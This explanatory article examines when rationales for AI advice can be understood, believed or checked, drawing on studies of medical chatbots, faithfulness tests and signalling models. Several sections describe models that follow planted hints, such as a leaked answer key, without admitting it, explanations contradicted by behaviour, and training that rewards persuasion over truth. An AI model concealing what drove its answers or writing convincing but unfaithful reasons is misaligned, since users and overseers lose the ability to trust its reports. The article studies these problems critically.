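# Explainable, credible and verifiable rationales for AI advice, and when it is rational to trust them

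## AI advice, its reasons and the choice to follow it

AI systems usually give reasons with their advice. A chatbot may back a suggestion about a medical symptom with several paragraphs of explanation, a diagnostic program may mark the part of a scan that most influenced its result, and a legal research tool may list earlier cases. A rationale is the set of reasons given with a piece of AI advice, whatever form they take. Researchers study whether people can understand rationales, what grounds people have for believing them, and how far people can check them. The practical question behind this research is when it is rational to follow the advice.

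Many people now have to decide whether to follow AI advice. In June 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots; in August 2024, only 33% had ever used one. According to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), 34% of adults use chatbots for health purposes, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of the company's own chatbot, covers some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. About 38,000 of them, or 6%, were requests for advice on what the user should do in their own life, and health was the largest single topic.

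Suppose someone gets a sudden, violent headache with a stiff neck and describes it to a chatbot. The chatbot advises lying down in a dark room and gives a page of reasons, such as that migraine is common, bright light makes it worse, and most headaches pass within hours. The reasons may all be true, but the symptoms also fit a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The person can follow the advice, ignore it and go to hospital, or check first, for instance by calling a nurse line.

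The advice in this example is real, though the page of reasons is imaginary. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what the patient should do. Most of them had a chatbot to consult. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of this kind of bleed. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

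### Four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. For the patient with the bleed, the combinations look like this:

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** (go to hospital) | Treatment in time | Underreliance: the bleed goes untreated |
| **Wrong advice** (lie down) | Overreliance: the bleed goes untreated | The person goes to hospital in spite of the reply |

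Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the terms this way. Checking the advice takes time or money and postpones the choice, which is still either to accept the advice or to reject it.

The table doesn't show how much harm each mistake does. In this example, both mistakes leave a bleed untreated. If the headache had been an ordinary migraine, the wrong advice would have been to rush to hospital, and overreliance would have led to a night in a waiting room.

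How often a person accepts advice shows little about how well they use it. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100. One user accepts only the 80 right answers. Another accepts 80 answers at random, so on average they accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject the other 16 right ones. Both users accept 80% of the advice, which matches the adviser's accuracy, and in that sense both have calibrated trust. But only the first has discernment, the ability to accept a larger share of right advice than of wrong advice.

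Participants in Bean and colleagues' study were poor at telling good chatbot suggestions from bad ones. The chatbot mentioned at least one relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, depending on the model. Yet fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, so many people left out a correct suggestion they had been given. They were not much better at rejecting wrong suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed in their final answers. All three models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's systems. With a better model, people have trouble sorting good suggestions from bad less often, but the problem remains.

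Treating advice as either accepted or rejected is a simplification, because people can follow it partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them a portfolio recommended by an AI model and let them revise. Four-fifths revised, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but they covered only about half the distance. Half the participants also received a short written rationale with the numbers, which made no detectable difference to how far they moved. When advice is a number or an allocation, overreliance and underreliance are matters of degree. The four-way table fits best when the choice is binary, such as whether to go to hospital.

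### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trusting advice from following it, though in everyday speech the two are nearly the same. The standard source is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which dealt with autopilots and factory controllers. It defines trust as the attitude of expecting an agent, human or machine, to help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance, which includes following advice, is a behaviour.

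In the psychological model that Lee and See adopt, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Workload and self-confidence also matter. An expert may overrule a system they think highly of because they are confident in their own judgement, or follow one they doubt because they are tired.

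Trust matters most when fully understanding a machine is impractical, and people can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship went off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" for the first kind of failure and "disuse" for the second. They also distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches what the machine can do, and resolution is how sharply trust changes as the machine's capability changes. A person with poor resolution trusts a good system and a bad one about equally.

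Later experiments also show a gap between trusting an AI and following its advice. In a fact-checking task, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendation, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement with the AI. Low trust was also useful to one participant, who explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

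The gap can be wider when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of a win to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they did.

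A much larger British trial seems to point the other way. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% reported having followed its advice, and the share stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. These figures are self-reported, though, and 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies also reported following advice, so the difference of 16 percentage points is the better measure of what the advice sessions added. People may also be easier to influence on a question they wanted help with than on how generous to be.

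### The forms a rationale takes

Rationales come in forms that give the reader very different things to look at.

| Form | What it shows the reader |
|---|---|
| Feature highlights | Which parts of the input weighed most, by some numerical measure |
| Written justification | An argument for the answer, in ordinary prose |
| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text that a language model wrote before its answer |
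| Summary of a trace | A shorter text that someone, usually a model, made from the trace |
| Citations | Which documents supposedly support a claim |
| Proof | A chain of steps from stated premises to the answer, each open to checking |

In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) doubt that highlights are honest explanations for ordinary users. Highlights look objective because they are calculated, but a highlight may reflect a correlation between part of the input and the output without identifying a cause. A company could also use highlights to win trust that its system has not earned.

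A written justification gives the reader sentences instead of scores. An early project, *Rationalization* (2017), trained a neural network to turn a software agent's states and actions into the kind of explanation a human would give for the same behaviour. The researchers did not require the explanation to match the agent's real decision process. They expected people without technical training to find it easier to follow and therefore to trust the agent more. Modern language models produce this kind of text fluently, but it too may not match the process behind the answer. As *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) puts it, "plausibility is not source tracking". A justification can be convincing and useful without revealing anything about what produced the answer.

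A reasoning trace seems closer to the source, since the model wrote it on the way to its answer. But traces are long, so readers often get something else. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to AI reasoning, in which the raw traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were too long to show. Instead, a model wrote a replacement that gave exactly three reasons for the decision, in the first person and as if working things out in the moment. The model also made a briefer version by cutting down the original trace with slight changes. That version keeps most of the trace's wording, but the longer one is new text in the style of a trace, and a reader who sees only the finished text can't know that.

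Citations are valuable if they lead to a real source outside the AI system. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined nearly 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable chatbot answer. The answer appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the exchanges, but contained a web address in only 1.33%. Their software sometimes mistook other phrases for appeals to authority. After allowing for this, they estimated that such appeals were still 10 to 20 times as common as web addresses. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges. In the rest they carried on without doing either, though some may have looked things up elsewhere. Biswas and Lin also cite *Mata v. Avianca*, the American court case in which lawyers submitted rulings that an AI system had invented.

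Some systems combine several forms of rationale. *EviGen* (2026) writes rationales for predictions from patients' medical records. For each factor behind a prediction, the clinician sees a summary, a word-for-word quotation with a reference to the original record, a short piece of reasoning and a score for how much the factor counted. A program then searches the record for each quotation and flags any that it cannot find. This check takes little computation and catches misquotations, but it cannot detect a bad inference from an accurate quotation or an important entry that the system never selected.

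Proofs are the most verifiable rationales, because a reader or a program can check every step. However, a proof is possible only when the question has an exact formulation, and "should I go to hospital with this headache?" does not.

### Three goals

Explainability is how well the recipient can understand from the rationale why the system gave that advice. Credibility consists of the grounds for belief provided by the source's record, competence and incentives. Verifiability is how well the recipient can establish that the advice is correct with less work than finding the answer alone.

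Trust and verifiability are different things. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats explanations as a source of both, and compares a good medical AI to a radiologist who writes a detailed report instead of giving only a diagnosis. A simple arithmetic example shows the difference. Suppose someone wants to know whether 8,051 is a prime number, and gets the answer "no" in one of three ways.

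- An anonymous note reads "83 × 97". One multiplication settles the matter. The reader knows nothing about the author or about how the author found the factors.
- A program reports that it tried the primes in order until one divided 8,051 exactly, but does not name the one that did. The reader understands perfectly why the answer is "no", and would have to repeat the search to confirm it.
- A program that has answered ten thousand such questions without a mistake returns the single word "no". There is nothing to understand or check, and still there is good reason to believe it.

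The page of reasons about the headache does well only on the first goal, in that anyone can follow it. It gives no information about how often the chatbot is right on such questions, or that would help the reader rule out a bleed. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues had to find other ways to judge the advice. One justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is thin evidence of credibility. Another improvised a way to verify the advice, by holding back some of the symptoms and later using them to test the conditions that the chatbot had proposed.

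The most important goal depends on what the person needs the rationale for. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness, which is how accurately a rationale reports what produced the answer. An engineer trying to repair the system would rank faithfulness higher.

### Who has to decide

People other than the user may also have to decide whether to trust an AI system. A doctor may consult it about a patient, who is affected by the result but may never see the rationale. Before that, a certifier or regulator may have had to decide whether to allow its use.

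The people who receive explanations of an AI system have different interests from one another and from the company that supplies the explanations. Mei and colleagues want transparency to give all these people the means to decide rationally, and for themselves, whether a system deserves trust. In their survey of the parties' aims, users want to judge whether a system is trustworthy, and regulators want to assess its fairness and legal compliance. The organisation that deploys the system may want to lead the user to take some action. The deployer chooses what to show, and a single explanation can serve its aim while defeating the user's.

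A user judges one answer along with its reasons, whereas a regulator rules on a system before it has given most of its advice. A sound rationale for one answer therefore helps the regulator little unless rationales of that kind hold up across the cases the system will handle.

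## Explainability: understanding a reason and knowing it is the real one

A rationale is a poor guide to how a system will treat other cases if it leaves out what produced the advice. Suppose a program concludes that a man has heart disease and gives his chest pain as the reason. The reason is easy to understand, and a cardiologist might find it convincing. But if the program would have cleared a younger man with the same pain, its conclusion also depended on the patient's age, and nobody could learn that from the rationale.

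People may call a rationale "explainable" because they can understand it, because it convinces them (plausibility), or because it describes what actually produced the answer (faithfulness). To know why the program gave its advice, a reader needs a rationale that is both understandable and faithful. Readers notice plausibility first, but it adds nothing to that knowledge.

### Understood, convincing or true to the source

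A researcher can test whether readers understand a stated reason by asking them to apply it to a new case. Someone who has understood the chest-pain rationale will expect the program to rate a patient without pain as healthier. That expectation shows only that the reader has understood the reason, because the program may rate the second patient quite differently from what the reader expects.

Researchers measure plausibility by asking people how convincing a rationale is, or by comparing it with the reasons people themselves would give. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) made the second kind of comparison in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. One of their test items pairs a sentence about five children playing soccer with the claim that ten children are playing, and the model has to recognise the contradiction. Human annotators marked "five" and "ten" as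 the important words. GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", while the smaller Llama 3 named "children" and "playing", neither of which shows the contradiction. Across the sentence pairs, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 53 out of 100 for overlap with the human choices, compared with 27 for words picked at random.

A rationale can match the one a person would give and still be unfaithful. A model might detect the contradiction from a quirk of the wording but name the words a person would name. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore also hid the words each model had named and asked the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on those words, although the remaining text may carry the same information. The words that models named when asked for their reasons scored lower on faithfulness than words chosen by numerical methods that trace an output back to the input.

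Simulatability is how well someone who has read the rationale can predict the system's answer to a changed input. It tests understanding and faithfulness together, because a reader will predict badly if they misunderstand a faithful rationale or if they perfectly understand an unfaithful one.

### Planting a cause

Faithfulness is hard to test mainly because nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's answer. Researchers get round this by introducing a cause themselves.

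1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint caused the switch. They set aside the cases in which it does not switch.
4. They check whether the rationale, usually the reasoning trace, acknowledges the hint.

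Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions from standard academic tests. In 10,276 runs with a written hint, the model switched to the wrong option that the hint favoured. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach the answer. It judged that 69.7% did, while the rest did not honestly explain the switch. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

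Young also scored the traces more leniently, accepting any trace that contained a telltale phrase and sending only the rest to a panel of three models. The results of the two methods differ most for the professor.

| What the hint tells the model | Trace relies on the hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Trace passes the phrase search or the panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
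| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the traces that followed the professor's hint passed the lenient procedure, but only about half passed when the judge checked whether the answer rested on the hint. In many of the others, the model presumably mentions the professor and then argues for the same option on different grounds. Whether such a trace is faithful depends on how much a rationale has to admit. Requiring it only to name an influence is a weak standard, because a reader may take the mention for an aside.

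The wording of the hints matters too. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models with the same six categories of hint. By Young's account, they found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which may reflect more explicit hints, an updated version of the model or a broader definition of acknowledgement. The percentage from such a test therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of the model's honesty alone.

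Users often read only the final answer, where models acknowledge the hint much less often than in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 runs in which the same 12 models gave the hinted answer. In 32.4% of these runs, a keyword search found words connected with the hint in both the trace and the answer. In 55.4% it found them only in the trace, and in 11.8% it found them in neither. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an extreme case, 93% of the traces contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did.

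Part of this gap may come from the method. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear in a long trace than in a short answer. An answer that states only the chosen option also counts as omitting the hint, even though it gives no reasons at all. But trace length alone cannot explain the pattern, since GPT-OSS-120B writes some of the shortest traces of the 12 models. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

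Tests that use planted hints have other limits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, questions both the faithfulness of models' explanations of themselves and the existing tests of it. One of its objections is that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a switch after a hint may be chance. Young reduced this risk by using settings meant to make the models' output repeatable, but ran each version of a question only once. The test also works only on models that follow the hints. As models improve, fewer do, and the remaining cases show less about how faithful the models' ordinary rationales are.

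Tests that rely on the reasoning trace also require the model to produce one. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Predicting the next answer

Testing simulatability requires no trick. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset, usually a real record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to the second case, with and without its earlier explanation. The experiment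 used 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *b* their accuracy with it, the score is

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For example, predictors who go from 70% to 79% have gained 9 of the 30 points available, which gives a score of 30%. A score of zero would mean that the explanation didn't help, and a negative score would mean that it made predictions worse. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, from absolute gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points. So models' explanations do contain information about how they decide, though much of their behaviour remains unpredictable, partly because of randomness. Qwen3-32B scored 36%, but its answers varied from run to run, so even a perfect predictor could have scored only about 78%.

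Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of all explanations left all five predictors with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas of this kind, where the average score was 6%, and most useful on diabetes, where it was 43%.

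Mayne and colleagues found little sign in their data on incomes that models hide embarrassing reasons. Changes in a person's education or occupation made a badly misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference. The researchers think the models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. If so, the unfaithful explanations are less sinister, but they still mislead users who rely on them.

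Fluent writing does not help much in predicting a model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of rationale from three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini had to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Reasoning traces raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications written after the answer raised it by less than 5. A stilted template sentence that quoted the most influential part of the passage added 10 to 17 points. When another model turned the influential material into smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

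In both experiments the reader was a language model. A person may skim a long trace that a model reads to the end, or know things the model doesn't, so these gains don't show how much people's predictions would improve.

### Credit for reasons and credit for explanations

A reader can predict a model's next answer from an explanation that contains nothing specific to that model. Most competent models will treat older patients as more likely to have heart disease, so any sensible explanation of the answer for one patient may help a reader guess the answer for another, even if whoever wrote it had no idea how the model works.

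*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* distinguishes between predicting a human decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Accurate predictions show that a language model has captured a pattern in what people choose, such as which gambles they prefer, and convincing rationales show that it can generate reasons. A system could do both by predicting a choice and then writing a rationale to fit the prediction. Before crediting it with explaining the decision, researchers need evidence that its account tracks what produced the decision.

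People can also give reasons that aren't the real ones. The paper cites a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many did not notice, and gave convincing reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists treat what people say about their own minds as data, and check it against behaviour, eye movements or response times. This weakens the defence some make of language models, that people's accounts of themselves are also imperfect and we accept them anyway.

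Suppose a model attributes someone's choice between gambles to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A model that only produces plausible explanations could have taken this one from a textbook. Researchers can test it by presenting the same outcomes as losses instead of gains and checking whether the choice shifts as loss aversion predicts. They also need to rule out other explanations that would produce the same choices, such as a general dislike of risk. If loss aversion predicts the choices and the other explanations don't, the model has explained choices of that kind in that setting.

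On a more permissive view, a rationale that helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision is an explanation for that purpose. The paper accepts that such a rationale is useful, but argues that this doesn't make it knowledge of why the decision happened.

The same standard suits a model's explanations of its own answers, and a test by Mayne and colleagues comes close to applying it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The other model was in the narrator's position, with no access to what went on inside the first, yet its explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the score was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family's model. Own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is some evidence that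 models have information about themselves that others lack. But most of the predictive value came from reasoning that any capable model could have supplied.

Reasoning traces show a similar split. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a trace from Llama 3 improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points.

### Correct inside, wrong on the page

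If the text is unreliable, one might look for the reasons inside the model. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to tie a model's written rationale to its internal activity. They trained small language models to write a rationale followed by a short claim that a program can check, such as how fast the running time of some code grows with its input. Together with each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict the checker's verdict from the model's internal activity over the words of the rationale. This pushed the model to represent the correct facts while it processed the rationale.

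The training succeeded by that measure. Coupling (the classifier's success at recovering the correct values) averaged 98.6% across twelve kinds of claim about code, compared with 28.6% for a model without the extra training. But the prose described other algorithms. One test item was selection sort, which repeatedly searches a list for the smallest remaining item and moves it into place. The model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length. Its prose was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass."

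This was typical. In a controlled rerun with GPT-2, a model from 2019, the written explanations gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, while random guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time. The text was grammatical, so a reader who did not know the code would have had no warning of the errors.

The experiment doesn't show that current systems write such nonsense, because the models were tiny and the researchers had partly taught them to do so by training them on code paired with mismatched explanations. The failed attempt to correct the prose is more widely relevant. Ananthula and Kumarappan increased the weight of the classifier's objective up to 10,000-fold, but the prose got no better, because that objective acts on the model's internal activity and doesn't train it to choose different words. They suggest rewarding models directly for written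 claims that pass the check.

Their result also limits what a developer can promise from internal measurements. A classifier may find the correct running time in a model's internal activity, but the user sees only the paragraph on the screen.

### An unfaithful rationale that checks out

Suppose a model gets a hard mathematics question and a leaked, correct answer key. The model copies the answer, writes a valid derivation and never mentions the key. A reader checks the derivation line by line and finds no mistake. The rationale misrepresents how the model got the answer, but it still shows that the answer is correct.

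For someone who only needs this answer, it is a good rationale, just as the note reading "83 × 97" was. Mathematicians publish proofs without the guesses and dead ends that led to them, and nobody thinks the proofs are worse for it. *In Search of Verifiability* ranks verifiability above faithfulness for single decisions of this kind.

Someone who has to rely on the model again has grounds to call the derivation a bad explanation, because the next answer key may be wrong and the derivation doesn't show that the model copies from keys. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system in schools or hospitals would want to know that it copies.

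Another objection concerns how systems are trained to produce such rationales. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, says explanations ought "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them". It argues that if developers reward a system for persuading people of a conclusion it has already reached, they reward it just as much when the conclusion is wrong, and so in effect train it to deceive people about its mistakes. Deception is easier because people tend to prefer simple explanations, whether or not the truth is simple. Even a rationale that can be checked today may therefore come from a system that has learned to write whatever readers accept.

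The more completely a reader can check the reasons, the less this objection matters. A reader who multiplies the factors will catch a false factorisation, so a system can convince that reader only by supplying real factors. But every sentence on the page of reasons about the headache can pass a check without ruling out a bleed, and the selection of reasons persuades the reader. If the advice actually came from a habit of reassuring people, the page has left out the one fact that might have sent the reader to hospital.

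## Credibility: when the source gives a reason to believe

The patient with the sudden headache cannot check most of what the chatbot writes, and neither can most people who ask for advice on medicine, law or money. They may still have good reason to believe an answer if its source deserves belief. Warranted credibility consists of facts about the adviser, whether or not the recipient knows them. Perceived credibility is what the recipient believes about those facts. A fluent style or confident tone can raise perceived credibility without raising warranted credibility.

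In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) compares a doctor's framed degree, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. The doctor faces heavy penalties for forging a degree, so the diploma is good evidence that she has one, though not proof that she is a good doctor. The manufacturer probably paid the celebrity, who may not use the product. The message takes almost no effort to leave, and the friend can say anything in it. A page of AI-written reasons is most like the telephone message, because a language model can argue for staying at home as easily as for going to hospital.

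### What warrants belief

A recipient has more reason to believe an adviser that is competent on the kind of question being asked, reports its confidence honestly, and has incentives that align with the recipient's.

Competence is specific to a subject. The program in the earlier example, which had answered ten thousand questions about prime numbers without a mistake, should be believed about the next number but not about headaches. People can learn an adviser's record from feedback on its past answers, or fall back on indirect signs such as those the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed for judging experts.

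An adviser reports its confidence honestly when, for example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives as 90% certain are right. Suppose two advisers each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first claims to be certain every time. The second claims to be certain on 60 questions and gets them all right, then says it is 50% certain on the other 40 and gets 20 right. They are equally competent, but only the second shows the recipient which 40 questions to take to another source.

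An adviser's incentives matter most when its track record doesn't cover the kind of question being asked. It may have a perfect record on questions where its interests match the client's, and still mislead the client on the first question where they differ.

However, a professional with good incentives may still give a false number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a professional who wants the client to reach a particular figure, which may be the true one, and who knows that the client may also ask a chatbot. The professional can ask the chatbot first to learn its answer. Suppose the professional wants the client to reach the true value of a house, which is £100,000. The chatbot's estimate is £80,000, and the client's own first guess is right. If the client weights every source equally and is certain to consult the chatbot, the professional's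 best reply is £120,000, because the three figures then average £100,000. If the chance of consultation is one half, the best reply is about £106,000, which leaves the client's estimate too high without the chatbot and too low with it. The model assumes that the client takes every figure at face value, but a client who suspected the slant would correct for it.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

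Economists call communication "cheap talk" when messages cost nothing to send and the recipient cannot verify them. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, works through the model's best-known special case, which needs only school algebra.

Suppose a financial adviser knows what share θ of a client's savings the client ought to invest. The client considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After hearing the adviser's message, the client invests a share *a*. The client's loss is (*a* − θ)², so the client wants to invest exactly θ. The adviser earns commission and has the loss (*a* − θ − *b*)², where the bias *b* is how much more than θ the adviser wants the client to invest. Both know *b*.

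If *b* is 0.1, exact reports are not credible. If the client believed every figure, the adviser would have a reason to add 0.1 to each, and a client who knew this would stop taking the figures literally. The adviser can still be credible when giving vaguer information, such as only whether θ is below or above some boundary *t*.

1. A client who hears "below" knows only that θ lies between 0 and *t*, and invests the midpoint, *t*/2.
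2. A client who hears "above" invests (1 + *t*)/2.
3. When θ is exactly *t*, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise the adviser would misreport some values close to *t*. The adviser's ideal, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two investments.
4. Halfway between them is *t*/2 + 1/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The boundary must be greater than zero, so two messages are possible only if *b* is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the client learns nothing. With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the client invests 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". Suppose θ is 0.25. The adviser would like the client to invest 0.35, but saying "above" would lead the client to invest 0.65. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.35, the adviser truthfully reports "below".

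A smaller bias allows more messages. In Wolitzky's version, each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.1, the two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and a third would not fit, but with *b* = 0.05 three fit. Messages are always vaguest towards the end of the range that the adviser favours, so a salesman's "you need a lot" is less informative than his "you need very little".

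Even the two-message version reduces the client's expected loss from 1/12, or about 0.083, to about 0.031. Both sides would do better if the adviser could be bound to exact honesty, because the client could then believe it fully. The client's loss would fall to zero and the adviser's from about 0.041 to 0.01. There is also always an equilibrium in which the client ignores every message and the adviser has no reason to make any of them informative, so shared interests make useful advice possible but don't guarantee it.

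Some claims are credible even when the adviser is extremely biased. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller only wants a sale. The seller's praise gives the buyer no reason to buy. But the seller has nothing to gain by lying about which good is better, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A shopping assistant that earns the same on every product could likewise be credible about which laptop suits a customer, but not about whether the customer needs one. If the shop earns more on one of the laptops, the comparison becomes suspect too.

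The model fits AI advice imperfectly because its adviser knows the answer and has a settled aim, while a language model may not know the answer or have a settled aim. The bias may come from the company that deploys the language model or from its training. The client in the example also knows the size of the bias, whereas chatbot users usually don't know whether anyone earns a commission. A client who wrongly assumed that *b* was zero would believe the adviser's exact figures and invest 0.1 too much every time.

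Reasons help the adviser in this model only if the client can check them. If the adviser could write an equally good page for either "below" or "above", the page gives the client no information beyond the one word.

### Evidence that nobody can forge

An adviser can give a reason to believe its claim by showing something that it could not show if the claim were false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers by Grossman and Milgrom, both from 1981. In those papers, people can withhold information but cannot lie, and withholding often fails.

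Suppose companies sell diagnostic programs that are right in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of cases, with equal numbers of each. Every company has a certified test result and may publish it or keep quiet. If buyers assumed that a silent company was average, at 75%, the companies with 80% and 90% would publish. The companies still silent would then average 65%, so those with 70% would publish too. Buyers can conclude that any company still silent has the worst result, so they learn every company's result without a law that requires publication.

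The argument rests on several assumptions:

- buyers know that the company has a result
- nobody can forge a result, and publishing costs nothing
- every company wants buyers to think its program as accurate as possible, and buyers know this
- buyers are sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news.

Relaxing only the first assumption lets some companies hide their results. Suppose half of the companies never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. If companies whose programs scored 60% or 70% also stay silent, the average silent program is right in about 72% of cases. Those companies prefer silence because 72% is better than their own scores, so only companies with 80% or 90% publish.

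The page of reasons about the headache fails as disclosure for a similar reason. Disclosure of hard evidence protects people who know what to ask for. A doctor would notice that nothing on the page helps rule out a bleed and would trust the advice less, but the patient doesn't know that a bleed is possible and so can't infer anything from the omission.

### An adviser that may be misaligned

In the cheap-talk model, the client knows which way the adviser is biased, but the user of an AI system may not know whether it is biased or in what direction. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study how to use such an adviser. With a known probability α, the adviser is aligned and reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise, it is misaligned and can send any message. The recipient looks for the rule for responding to messages that has the best guaranteed result, assuming a misaligned adviser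 tries to do as much damage as possible.

The best rule is simple when the question is whether a statement is true and the recipient can adjust the response by degrees. The adviser reports a probability. The trust region is an interval around the recipient's own starting estimate. The recipient takes reports inside this interval at face value and combines them with any private information. If a report falls outside, the recipient acts as though the adviser had reported the nearest edge.

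The influence of extreme reports is capped because a hostile adviser gains most from them. Such an adviser would claim near-certainty whenever that did the most harm, whereas an honest one is rarely close to certain. A near-certain report is therefore more likely than a moderate one to come from a hostile adviser. The cap limits the damage and has little downside when the adviser is honest.

The width of the region depends on α. The figures below follow from Dworczak and Smolin's formulas, assuming a recipient who starts at 50% and has squared loss, and an adviser whose honest beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

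| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Reports to take at face value |
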